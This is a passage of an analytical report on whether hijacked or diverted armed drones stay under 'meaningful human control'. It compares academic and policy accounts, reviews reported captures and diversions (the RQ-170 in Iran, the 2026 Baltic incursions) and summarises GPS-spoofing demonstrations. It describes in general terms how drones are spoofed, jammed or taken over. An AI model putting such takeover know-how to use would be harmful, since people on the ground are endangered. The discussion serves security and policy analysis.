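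They also describe how responsibility can be lost between two groups. Programmers know a machine's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. The same can easily happen with security. Engineers know that a data link is weak and expect commanders to allow for it, while commanders expect the engineers to have fixed it. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the drone is outside meaningful human control before it takes off.

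In one of their examples, a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink, even if the driver was too impaired to avoid it. In another, a driver is not responsible because someone secretly tampered with the brakes. A commander whose drone is hijacked resembles the driver with the damaged brakes, unless they knew the drone was vulnerable and launched it anyway. In that case they are closer to the drunk driver, although the launch led to the deaths only through the hacker's deliberate choice.

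### Control before, during and after an attack

Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for the Geneva delegates, gives a more practical account. It starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control either.

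Their account has four key elements:

1. Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.
2. Accurate information for the user about the outcome they want, the technology and the context.
3. Timely human action, and the potential to intervene in time.
4. Accountability to a certain standard.

These elements apply before hostilities, when people design, buy and train with the weapon; during attacks; and afterwards, when people have to answer for what happened.

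Judged only by what happens during the attack, the hacker has a strong claim to control, because they have a live picture, choose the moment and can call the attack off. Roff and Moyes also require someone to exercise control at the tactical level, where a person can apply legal judgment to an individual attack, so general orders from a commander higher up are not enough. They meant this as a limit on autonomous weapons that move from one target to the next without fresh orders. In a hijack, the requirement strengthens the hacker's claim, because the hacker is the only person at the tactical level. The launching state's limits on the mission may be sensible, but on this account they would not amount to control over the attack.

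The word "user" causes a similar problem. Roff and Moyes describe technology as a tool for turning a user's intent into outcomes, and they want a system to adapt if the user's goal changes. They don't say that a user needs permission, so if the hacker is now the user, a drone that switches smoothly to the hacker's goal is behaving as it should.

The failure in the hypothetical strike began before the strike itself. Roff and Moyes want designers to plan for "graceful degradation", so that a fault or an outside shock does not end in catastrophe. A drone that lets a hacker fire its missile fails that standard. They also want operators to be able to query a system about its goals, which could reveal a goal that nobody in the chain of command set. That would help less against an intruder who has altered the software, because they may have altered the responses too.

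For Roff and Moyes, accountability has to work in advance as well as afterwards, since people behave differently when they expect consequences. They write that whoever exerts control is responsible through the accountability system "within which they are operating". An enemy air force officer who steals a drone operates within such a system, but a lone hacker does not in any useful sense. The officer's strike could therefore be under meaningful human control when an identical strike by the hacker would not be.

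That looks odd to people inside the building, but it is defensible if the purpose of human control is to keep the use of force within institutions that can restrain it. Roff and Moyes do not discuss intruders, so this reading goes beyond what they wrote.

Accounts of meaningful human control describe command responsibility as a doctrine under which negligent commanders answer for the crimes of subordinates under their effective control. Holding commanders responsible for people outside that control would be strict liability, or liability without fault. A hacker is not a subordinate of the launching state's commander, so the doctrine does not fit. The commander could then be held responsible only for their own mistakes before the launch, which Roff and Moyes's first period covers.

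The account's weakness is that none of its four elements has a threshold. Roff and Moyes admit that it may be difficult to specify how much of each is enough, and they regard where to draw the line as a political choice. Their account can be used to identify poor security as a failure of human control, but not to determine how good security has to be.

### Safeguard, accountability and moral agency

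In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini derive what human control must do from the main objections to autonomous weapons. Such weapons may be unable to follow the laws of war, may leave nobody to hold responsible, and may violate human dignity. Human control must therefore act as a fail-safe that stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing them excessive harm. It must also secure the legal conditions for holding somebody responsible, and ensure that a moral agent, and not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

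A hijacker does some of these jobs surprisingly well. The hacker is plainly a moral agent. The dignity objection is that people who face a machine cannot appeal to their attacker's humanity. The people in the building can, at least in principle, since the hacker could notice a child at a window and hold fire. This argument is about the victims' relationship to their attacker, so it makes no difference whether anybody authorised the hacker.

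Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that when an autonomous weapon carries out a strike, a court may be unable to find anybody who had the intent, knowledge or recklessness that criminal law requires. This problem is much smaller after a hijack because the hacker has intent, even if nobody can identify them.

The hijacker does not fulfil the human's role as a fail-safe, which is to catch a malfunction before it kills people. In the hypothetical strike, the malfunction is that the drone obeys the hijacker, who is also the only person still able to stop it. The authorised operator was meant to be the safeguard but has no working controls.

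Amoroso and Tamburrini's main practical proposal is a set of control privileges reserved for human operators. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who selects the target | The human's part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human | Starts the attack |
| L2 | A human, from a program's suggestions | Chooses which target to attack |
| L3 | A program | Must approve before the attack |
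| L4 | A program | Supervises and can abort |
| L5 | A program, following goals set earlier | None after planning or activation |

By default, states would use only L1 and L2, but they could agree internationally on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. For example, L4 might be acceptable for systems that defend occupied sites against incoming missiles, and L3 for targets that people had already identified during planning. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider L5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

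The scale gives an absurd result when applied literally to a hijack. Suppose a state launches an L5 drone, which selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. An intruder seizes it, turns off the targeting program and flies the drone by hand. By this scale, the hijack has improved human control, because it has moved the drone from the level that Amoroso and Tamburrini reject to the level they like best.

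They would presumably reply that the scale describes how states should use their own weapons, and that the privileges belong to operators whom the state has trained and appointed. That is a good reply, but the privileges are "exclusive" only in that they belong to humans rather than machines. To exclude an intruder, the scale would have to add that only some humans have them.

Their discussion of training does mention hostile interference. They list "software agents performing cyberattacks" among the things that can degrade a weapon's performance, and they want military personnel to understand such limits. On this view, a cyberattack is a disturbance that makes the weapon less predictable, much as an unfamiliar battlefield would, rather than a rival human's attempt to use the weapon.

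They also want operators to receive information that a human can understand and an explanation of why the machine recommends an attack. These explanations would expose many accidental errors but would be much less reliable against hidden tampering. An intruder who can falsify a target's position may also be able to make the explanation match it, so the operator would see no discrepancy.

The default also has the security weakness that Foust saw in remotely piloted drones. A human who has to choose each target during the flight needs a working link until the drone attacks, so a rule designed to keep humans in control may give a hacker more opportunity to take over.

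### Judgment and command instead of control

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not use the word "control", and "appropriate" leaves it flexible. In a 2018 statement quoted by Amoroso and Tamburrini, the United States rejected one fixed level of human judgment for every context. Vignard, quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, described "judgment" as more passive than "control".

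During a hijack, the authorised operator might see the building through a camera feed that the hacker has not cut, and judge correctly that it is a family home, but be unable to stop the missile. The American phrase refers to judgment "over the use of force", so it presumably requires judgment that can affect the strike. The stranded operator would not satisfy it. The hacker might, since the Pentagon's definition of an operator does not exclude intruders.

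The full wording of the 2012 directive requires weapons to allow "commanders and operators" to exercise this judgment. A lone hacker is arguably an operator without a commander. An enemy air force has both, so the phrase again favours a military hijacker over a private one. The requirement also applies to designers. A drone that gave its authorised operator excellent controls met the requirement when it was built, but it is hard to say whether the drone still does when a stranger uses the same controls. The directive covers intruders in separate provisions on failures and tampering.

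*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) draws on military doctrine to propose replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human command. It quotes the Australian Defence Force's view that a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and lead. The same doctrine defines control as authority that a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. Under these definitions, the hacker would have neither command nor control. The argument that a hijack only passes control from one human to another therefore relies on the everyday meaning of "control".

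The proposal builds on mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. In the paper's fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a self-driving vehicle and orders it to report back if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle requests permission, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves afterwards because the vehicle exceeded the limit to save the soldier.

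Something similar could happen to a drone that loses its link. On this view, a jammed drone may remain under human command as long as it pursues the commander's intent. That is reassuring for an ambulance, but with an armed drone it gives the jammer a new kind of influence, because cutting the link causes the machine to relax a limit that a human had set. The jammer can choose when the drone starts to decide more for itself, though not what it does next.

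Like Foust, the paper argues that relying on a link gives an opponent more ways to attack. It supports this with doctrine, other literature and the fictional mission, but does not measure how much safer a less closely supervised machine would be.

A hacker can never have command in this sense, but the definition does not enable a machine to recognise who does. If an intruder passed off an order as the commander's, the machine would pursue the order's purpose on its own initiative. The paper also envisages machines that divide a mission into parts and delegate them to other machines, so one false order could spread well beyond the drone that received it. The definition would not prevent the resulting attack, even though nobody would have commanded it.

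### The accounts applied to the five outcomes

The table shows whether a hijacked drone remains under the kind of human control, judgment or command that each account requires. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from an account's conditions. The other three rest on similar cases that the accounts' proponents discuss.

| Outcome | Tracking and tracing | Before, during and after | Safeguard, accountability and moral agency | Human judgment | Human command |
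|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Depends\*: yes if the preset instructions still fit the commander's reasons | Partly\*: people made the earlier decisions, but nobody can intervene | Depends\*: yes for a target a human chose, no for one the drone picks | Depends\*: yes if people judged the attack before the link failed | Yes, if the drone keeps to the commander's intent |
| Diversion | No: the drone responds to a false position | No\*: the user's information about the context is false | No\*: nobody catches the error | No\*: nobody judged an attack on that place | No\*: the drone has left the mission it was given |
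| Capture | Depends\*: the drone responds to the intruder, whose reasons may not count | Not applicable\*: there is no attack, though the design failed earlier | Not applicable\*: nobody selects or attacks a target | Not applicable\*: nobody uses force | No\*: the commander can no longer direct the drone |
| Hostile use | Depends\*: yes unless only designated people's reasons count | Depends\*: yes only if the hacker answers to some institution | Partly\*: a moral agent decides, but the safeguard has gone | Probably yes\*: the hacker counts as an operator | No\*: the hacker has no authority |
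| Hidden tampering | No: false data keep the drone from tracking the facts | No\*: the operator lacks accurate information | No\*: the operator cannot catch what they cannot see | Doubtful\*: the operator judges, but on false facts | Partly\*: authority is intact, but the strike defeats the commander's intent |

Under all three accounts, control has failed in cases of diversion and hidden tampering, because each account requires accurate information in some form and both kinds of interference corrupt it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for example, mention aircraft that crashed because of faulty sensors or inaccurate position data. They were thinking of accidents, but the same reasoning applies to errors caused on purpose.

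The accounts differ most clearly on hostile use. The hacker has accurate information and acts deliberately, so conditions designed to exclude careless humans and unpredictable machines do not exclude the hacker. Only the human command account clearly excludes the hacker, because only it already requires authority. Any of the other accounts could do the same by requiring that the launching state appointed the person in control. This would change very little in ordinary cases, where the state has appointed the operator anyway.

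The requirement would also have to allow for any responsible chain of command, not only the launching state's. If only the state that launched a drone could appoint its operator, a captured enemy drone, refitted and flown by the soldiers who captured it, would never be under meaningful human control. That cannot be right, since armies have always used captured weapons. The launching state might not like the result, because an enemy air force that hijacked a drone in flight could then claim to have met the requirement, although a lone hacker still could not.

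The accounts have a different gap when a drone is captured. Three of them concern the use of force, so they barely apply when an opponent has an armed drone on the ground but has not yet fired its weapons. The launching state has already lost something important by then, and Feaver's term "positive control" describes that loss better than most accounts of meaningful human control do.

### What definitions can and cannot settle

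If control requires only a human decision, a hijacker can bring an autonomous weapon back under human control by stealing it. If the human must also belong to a responsible chain of command, stealing the weapon is not enough, but some enemy hijackers would still qualify. If the weapon itself must respond to the right people, and not merely to whoever has the link, then poor security is a defect in human control even if no intruder ever appears. The last position seems the most reasonable, because it identifies the defect while somebody can still repair it. A government that rejected it would need another reason to say that a vulnerable drone was under adequate human control.

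Defining meaningful human control does not establish how often intruders take over armed drones, or whether they ever have. If takeovers are extremely rare and jamming is common, the hardest conceptual case matters little in practice, and an army may do better to worry about what its drones do when they lose their link. The accounts also don't determine who is liable, because courts and governments apply their own legal tests, such as whether a state directed the hacker or whether a commander took feasible precautions. A commander may be liable for a strike that nobody on their side controlled under any of these accounts.

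## Reported captures and diversions of military drones

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder taking over an armed drone in flight and using it to kill someone. The reported cases are mostly captures and diversions, and most date from 2026, when Ukrainian drones bound for targets in Russia ended up in Finland and the Baltic states.

### American drones in 2009 and 2011

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been recording live video from American Predator drones. American troops had found the footage on the militants' laptops. The drones transmitted the video without encryption. The Pentagon had known about this weakness since the Bosnian war of the 1990s but had assumed local opponents could not exploit it. Officials told the newspaper they had no evidence that militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight.

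This case fits none of the five outcomes, because the authorised operators lost nothing but secrecy. Unlike the hijacker in the hypothetical strike, the militants could only watch the drone's pictures, but this was still useful because it could show them whether the drone was following them.

In October 2011 Wired reported that malware had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews fly drones over distant war zones. According to Wired, the program recorded the crews' keystrokes and kept returning after technicians removed it. The Air Force replied that the malware was a common program for stealing login details, that it had infected a support network separate from the flight controls, and that pilots could fly safely throughout.

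The Air Force knew the most about the infection but also had the most reason to play it down. Even on Wired's account, nobody has shown that the malware changed a command, a picture or a map. As far as anyone has established, the infection was only a warning that such hidden tampering was possible.

### The stealth drone that Iran captured

The most famous claim of a takeover concerns the RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. In early December 2011 Iran announced that it had one, found about 225 kilometres inside its border with Afghanistan. It said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the aircraft and landed it with little damage. The United States said only that it had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan, and unnamed officials added that the CIA had been operating it. Within days President Obama asked for the aircraft back, confirming that it was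 American.

It is still unclear how the drone came down. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had cut the drone off from its operators and then deceived it about its position, so that it landed in Iran at a place its computers identified as its base in Afghanistan. If his account is true, this was a hijack in the strict sense.

American specialists disputed Iran's claim to have landed the RQ-170 by electronic interference. Aeronautical engineers pointed out that the aircraft took its flight path from inertial sensors rather than from GPS, so a false satellite signal should not have been enough to land it. Some officials said it had broken into three pieces, which Iran reassembled for display, and this would mean it had crashed. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, attributed the loss to "a problem with the aircraft". Another official said there was no sign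 of hostile fire, but that does not count against Iran's account, since electronic interference would not leave such a sign.

Some Americans thought the claim was possible. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, thought the airframe was too intact for an engine or navigation failure, which left an electronic attack or a glitch in the command system. At least one American source conceded that Iran could have broken the data link.

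Iran certainly captured the aircraft, but its claim to have hijacked it remains unconfirmed. The simplest explanation of the undisputed facts is probably that the link failed, for whatever reason, and the aircraft followed its own software until it came down. Iran's version also requires that Iran deceived the aircraft about its position, and the detailed account of that comes from one engineer on Iran's side, which benefited from the story.

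Regardless of how Iran captured the unarmed American RQ-170, it seems to have used the drone to develop an armed one. In 2014 Iran displayed what it called a copy, which people familiar with the RQ-170 dismissed as a mock-up that could not fly. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone whose design, according to Israeli media, was largely based on the RQ-170. Iran's semi-official news agency had said that the Iranian model could carry four precision-guided bombs.

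### Later claims from Iran and an Iran-linked group

In autumn 2026 Iran claimed to have captured American MQM-170s, a type that the US Army has used as a flying target for training air-defence crews. The claim should be treated like the one from 2011. Iran did have the Sentinel, but its account of how it got the aircraft still lacks independent support. Even if Iran has the MQM-170s, that would not show that it took over their controls, because its gunners could have shot them down or they could have run out of fuel.

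A weaker claim came in June 2026, when Handala, a hacker group linked to Iran, said it had had access to images from FBI surveillance drones for months and threatened the football World Cup, which had just begun. Space War's *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones*, an AFP report, said that the SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremists, disputed the evidence. One of Handala's videos came from a software company's December 2024 promotional clip, which showed an American police department surveying tornado damage.

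The FBI's drones are not military, and Handala claimed only to have seen their pictures, as the militants in Iraq had done. Even if the claim were true, the authorised operators would have kept control. At least one piece of Handala's evidence has been exposed as false, so there is little reason to believe the rest without independent confirmation.

### Ukrainian drones in Finland and the Baltic states, March 2026

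Ukraine's long-range strike drones fly programmed routes to oil ports and military sites in north-west Russia, some of them up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory. The routes pass close to Latvia and Estonia. In August 2025, after a night of Ukrainian strikes, fragments of a stray Ukrainian drone turned up near Elva in Estonia. In March 2026, drones came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours.

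Military Times reconstructed three drone incidents in the Baltic states. On the night of 23 March, a Ukrainian drone crashed in the Varėna district of Lithuania, near the border with Belarus, after an attack on the Russian port of Primorsk. Lithuanian authorities said it had flown over Belarus. At about 2:30 a.m. on 25 March, another drone entered Latvia from Russia and exploded in the Krāslava region, about ten minutes after radar detected it. At 3:43 a.m., a third drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in eastern Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Nobody was hurt at Auvere, and the plant's output did not change.

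The head of Estonia's Internal Security Service confirmed that the Auvere drone was Ukrainian, and the foreign minister said it "was not directed at Estonia". Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, commander of the Estonian forces, was fairly confident that it carried explosives and was either an attack drone or a decoy. Air defences intercepted none of the three. Merilo explained that his forces could not shoot near the Russian border if there was any risk of the effects reaching Russian territory.

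Two drones then crashed near Kouvola, Finland, on 29 March, and Finnish authorities confirmed that at least one of the drones that came down that month was Ukrainian. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) reports that Kyiv apologised. Two more drones fell in Estonia on 31 March, around Lake Peipus and Hammaste.

If somebody interfered with the drones in these cases, the most likely outcome is diversion. Latvia's deputy chief of joint staff, Egils Leščinskis, said the Krāslava drone might have veered off course by itself or been affected by electronic warfare. Over such distances a small navigation error can grow into a large one. A drone that drifted into Latvia by itself would not fit any of the five outcomes, since they all begin with an intruder. It would be an accident involving an armed drone, although the people of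 Krāslava could not have distinguished it from a diversion.

The chimney shows how hard it is to infer intent from an impact. Someone may have chosen the power station because it looks like an obvious military target, but a chimney is also one of the tallest things in a flat landscape, so a lost drone flying low could easily hit one by chance.

### The Rēzekne oil depot

The incident with the largest political effect took place in Latvia on 7 May. According to *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026), two drones flew in from Russia and hit a fuel depot at Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four empty storage tanks and left about 30 square metres smouldering. Nobody was injured. Schools closed, and the authorities declared alerts in three municipalities.

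Reports differ on how many drones hit the depot. Höller describes two. The Kyiv Independent writes that several entered the country and one crashed near the depot, while Livingstone mentions one drone that exploded on impact.

Latvian officials first defended the decision not to shoot, saying they could not guarantee the safety of people on the ground. Defence minister Andris Sprūds then reversed that position, saying drones had to be shot down. Prime minister Evika Siliņa said he had lost her trust and the public's, and he resigned on 10 May. The dispute divided the governing coalition, and Siliņa announced her resignation on 14 May.

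For several days Latvian officials avoided publicly confirming where the drones had come from, though they reportedly had evidence. On 10 May Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Ukraine had launched them at targets in Russia and that Russia had deliberately diverted them using electronic warfare. Ukraine apologised again.

A Ukrainian drone hit a fuel depot in Latvia, a friendly country, and the two people who lost their posts were Latvian officials. Neither had any part in launching the drones or interfering with them. They answered for Latvia's failure to stop the drones, not for the strike itself.

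### The shoot-down over Estonia and Ukraine's apologies

On 19 May a Romanian fighter on NATO duty shot down a drone over southern Estonia, the first time an allied jet had destroyed one believed to be Ukrainian. The drone entered from Russia at around noon, and the jet, which was on a training flight, hit it with a single missile at 12:14. The Estonian military had been tracking the drone before it crossed the border and said it decided to shoot to limit the danger to people and infrastructure, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026).

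Ukraine's foreign ministry spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, apologised to Estonia and "all of our Baltic friends" for incidents he called unintended. He blamed Russia for redirecting the drones and insisted that Ukraine used Russian airspace, not Estonian or Latvian, to reach its targets. Ukraine repeatedly apologised that spring, accepting that the drones were its own but denying that it had meant to send them where they went.

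The Baltic governments largely agreed. Estonia's foreign minister blamed Russia's war, and the foreign ministry's most senior official said the choice had been made "in Moscow, not in Kyiv". But Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, also urged Kyiv to tighten its control of the drones, and his Polish counterpart said Ukraine "must be more precise". These allies thought a state could be the victim of interference and still owe its neighbours better precautions.

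On 20 May a drone alert sent people in Vilnius to shelters, closed the airport and cleared the Lithuanian parliament. It was the capital's first such alert since 2022.

### Incidents from June to November

The incursions continued after May. In June, French fighter jets shot down a drone over Latvia, according to Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* (2026), which drew on Estonian reporting. By November it was often difficult to tell whose drones they were. EconoTimes' *Latvia Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian* (2026) describes two drones that Latvia detected on successive days and attributed to opposite sides of the war.

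| Date | Place | What happened | Whose drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Rõuge, Estonia | Crashed drone found | Ukrainian, according to Estonia |
| 24 August | Aakre, Estonia | Debris found; nobody knows when the drone arrived | Ukrainian, according to Estonia |
| 1 November | Latvia | Drone entered and crossed back into Russia | Probably Russian, of the Geran attack type |
| 2 November | Latvia | Drone crashed; still missing the next day | Probably Ukrainian |
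| 11 November | Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia | One drone crossed all three countries | Unknown that night; Estonia later listed it with the Ukrainian drones |
| 27 November | Latvia, Estonia | Alerts in both countries; fighters took off | Latvia could not identify its drone; Estonia reported Ukrainian ones up to this date |

The night of 11 November was the most serious of these. At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace while Ukraine was attacking north-west Russia, where the port area of Ust-Luga caught fire (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, Reuters). One drone warning covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. No injuries were reported. NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026),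 which also mentions dozens of sightings of suspected weather balloons coming from Belarus.

*The Baltic states declared an air raid alert over an unidentified drone*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, traces the drone from Lithuania through Latvia to southern Estonia. Less than an hour after the first Estonian warnings, the authorities also warned two northern counties, including Ida-Viru, which borders Russia and contains Auvere. This path looks more like a displaced version of the drone's route to the Gulf of Finland than the result of somebody steering it towards Kaunas. It isn't proof, because a drone with a broken navigation system might have flown the same way.

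On 27 November, Latvian forces launched an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying the intruder. The military did not know whether the intruder had been destroyed, according to Cole (2026) in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*.

Martin Herem, by then Estonia's defence minister, published figures showing that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace that year, on 12 different days. Six had crashed on Estonian territory, including the one that the Romanian jet destroyed. ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) reports that he named human or technical error in the drone's settings, Russian electronic warfare, and Russian missiles or gunfire as possible causes. He added that nobody could give a substantiated explanation of why the drone of 11 November had left its course.

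### Whether Russia sends the drones there on purpose

Ukraine maintains that Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones towards NATO countries, and Lithuania has also accused Russia of steering them into allied airspace. Höller called Sybiha's statement of 10 May the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses this tactic. But Sybiha was speaking for a government that had just hit an ally's fuel depot and had a strong motive to blame someone else. Military Times left the question open after the March incidents. It suggested that electronic defences around Russian ports might have diverted the drones unintentionally, and noted that Western officials were describing the incidents as accidents.

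Russian propaganda after the incidents is sometimes cited as evidence of a plan, but it is consistent with both a deliberate diversion meant to divide Russia's opponents and an accident that Russian officials exploited. Russian outlets claimed that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukraine, and on 19 May Russia's foreign intelligence service alleged that Ukrainian drone troops were already stationed in Latvia. Former president Dmitry Medvedev suggested that the Baltic countries should invoke NATO's collective defence clause against Ukraine.

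Herem's count is a better test of whether Russia can steer drones into Estonia whenever it wants. He noted that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia, but only 39 had entered Estonian airspace, most of them for only minutes. He used this to defend Ukraine, since a country using Estonian airspace as a corridor would presumably send more than a few drones through it. The low number also makes it less likely that Russia can divert drones there at will. Russia might have the ability and use it rarely, but the incursions seem easier to explain as a by-product of its ordinary defence.

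Russia's exact intent would still matter. A Russian unit that wants to protect a port may not care where the drones go afterwards. Another might push them westwards, hoping to cause trouble in Latvia. The second unit would be more to blame, but no one would have picked out the tanks at Rēzekne in either case. This would be hostile use only if someone in Russia could choose the point of impact, and no evidence published so far shows that. Even so, a diversion aimed roughly at a country is more than an accident, and how the law should treat it is a separate question.

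### Spoofing, jamming and Lithuania's count of transmitters

The claim that Russia "redirects" drones makes most sense if Russia is spoofing them, since a jammer cannot steer a drone. Officials have described the interference inconsistently. Lithuania spoke of spoofing, the Estonian military named both spoofing and jamming after the shoot-down on 19 May, and a senior Estonian official blamed the incursions on "Russian jamming". Some speakers may be using "jamming" for every kind of electronic interference, as newspapers often do.

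Lithuania's communications regulator has provided the most specific evidence about spoofing. Its deputy head, Darius Kuliešius, told Reuters in May that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36. He put their range at up to 450 kilometres but did not explain how the regulator had measured it. The Straits Times carried the report as *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says*, which noted that Russia had frequently denied such accusations.

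Lithuania has an interest in the matter, but Alexander Litreev, a cybersecurity expert, called the estimate "quite realistic" in The Insider's *Lithuania says Russia can falsify GPS signals up to 280 miles deep*. He also warned that the number of transmitters may change constantly, and some Russian equipment is easy to move, so the figure of 36 is best read as an estimate for one point in time.

A twelvefold increase shows that Russia can interfere far more than before, but it does not explain any particular crash. These signals travel in nearly straight lines, and the curve of the Earth hides low-flying aircraft from distant transmitters, so a transmitter on the ground can reach an airliner at cruising height from much farther away than it can reach a drone flying at 100 metres. Accounts of the range also differ, as the regulator's map showed interference across Estonia, while The Insider's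 description of the 450 kilometres includes only the south. Auvere is in the north-east, so the Kaliningrad antennas are a doubtful explanation for the drone that hit its chimney. Defences nearer to the Russian ports are a likelier one, unless the drone had gone wrong much earlier in its flight.

Kuliešius did point to one link between the interference and the strikes. Mobile phone networks near Kaliningrad are disrupted most during Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia, and online bus timetables in the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda stop working because they track the buses by GPS. That supports the view that Russia increases its interference to defend itself against drones. It gives less support to the idea of a separate campaign against the Baltic states, which would have no reason to wait for Ukrainian attacks unless it aimed to divert Ukrainian drones.

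### Whether the drones chose the depot themselves

Ukraine has been attacking oil installations in Russia, so lost drones hitting an oil depot would be a striking coincidence. Russian operators might have chosen the depot, but that would require a precision nobody has demonstrated.

The drones might also have found the depot themselves. Some attack drones can compare the view from an onboard camera with a stored description of the target and steer towards whatever matches. Such a drone, sent to hit storage tanks in Russia and arriving over Latvia with a false position, could have recognised tanks there and attacked them. Whether the drones at Rēzekne worked this way is an open question. One drone hitting a depot by chance is easier to believe than two, although two drones with the same route and navigation error might have come down close together.

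If software did select the tanks, the case would be harder to classify than an ordinary diversion. Russian interference would have sent the drone off course, and the software would have followed a description that Ukrainian planners had written for a target elsewhere, but no human would have decided to attack Rēzekne. Interference could therefore cause a real loss of human control over a target even without a hijacker steering the drone. The case would also matter for the design of such software, because a drone meant to cope with jamming by recognising its target will keep looking for one when it is over the wrong country.

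### What reports of incidents leave out

The rate at which military drones are captured or diverted cannot be calculated from these reports. Herem's figures come closest, since 39 drones out of thousands would be at most about two per cent. But that rate covers only one country, includes drones that strayed for any reason, and depends on detection. Estonian radar detects objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and nobody knew about the drone at Aakre until its debris turned up. There is no figure for takeovers because nobody publishes how many drones fly with vulnerable links or how many attempts fail.

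Secrecy keeps an unknown number of cases out of the public record, probably including the most important ones. A state that loses a drone to an intruder has reason to hide the weakness, and the intruder may want to exploit it again. In 2011 American officials first said the lost RQ-170 belonged to the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, and only later acknowledged that it was the CIA's. Iran publicised that loss because it had an aircraft to display. Hidden tampering provides no such evidence, so it is the outcome least likely to be reported. The lack of a confirmed killing with a hijacked drone is therefore decent evidence that such killings are uncommon, but weak evidence that none has occurred.

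Governments and armed groups also make claims to influence opinion. On 6 August Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, warned that Russia might rebuild a drone from captured Ukrainian wreckage and send it against Baltic infrastructure so that investigators would blame Ukraine. ComplexDiscovery's *Lithuania’s false-flag warning puts drone attribution on NATO’s eastern flank* notes that he disclosed no intelligence behind the warning and that nobody has independently verified it. Kaunas did not think such an attack was imminent.

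Whatever its basis, the warning describes a real weakness in this kind of evidence. Investigators usually identify a stray drone from its wreckage, which can show who built it but not necessarily who launched or diverted it. Estonia examined the surviving parts of the drones that crashed there and could not disprove Ukraine's statement that it had not routed them through Estonian airspace, but this does not prove the statement.

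In the same week, a decoy drone, probably Ukrainian, exploded in a Bulgarian field about a kilometre from a gas pipeline compressor station. Bulgarian officials saw no reason to think the incident was deliberate, and Ukraine denied targeting Bulgaria. Nobody explained why the decoy was carrying explosives.

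## What security tests and audits of drones and weapons have found

Security tests are a useful check on incident reports because testers start with a working machine, know what somebody did to it and can watch the result, whereas investigators of a stray drone work backwards from wreckage. But testers choose the machine, the attackers and the conditions, and those choices affect what they find.

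### Civilian drones that strangers could steer

In June 2012 a team at the University of Texas at Austin, led by the engineer Todd Humphreys, used false satellite signals to divert a small drone in flight. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), one motive was Iran's claim to have captured an American drone by similar means. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes several "capture" demonstrations, including one in which the false signals forced the drone straight down. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues published a paper on the work, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, in the Journal of Field Robotics in 2014.

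UT Austin's announcement, *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, described the test as the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone by GPS spoofing. It added that the loss of an American drone over Iran had not proved this was possible.

The Texas drone was an easy target. Unmanned Systems Technology described it as unprotected and the conditions as ideal. The drone relied on civil GPS signals, which are not encrypted or authenticated (checked for who sent them), according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), from the university's wireless research group, WNCG. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, and the RQ-170 reportedly did not steer by GPS, so the test made Iran's claim only slightly more believable.

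The spoofers also gained limited control. They could move the aircraft by falsifying its position, but they could not see its camera feed or send it commands. That would be enough to divert an armed drone but not to carry out the hypothetical strike.

In December 2013 the security researcher Samy Kamkar released SkyJack, a drone that sought out other drones of one popular consumer make and took them over. Its pilot could then fly the captured drones and see their camera pictures. The attack worked because the consumer drones had no authentication.

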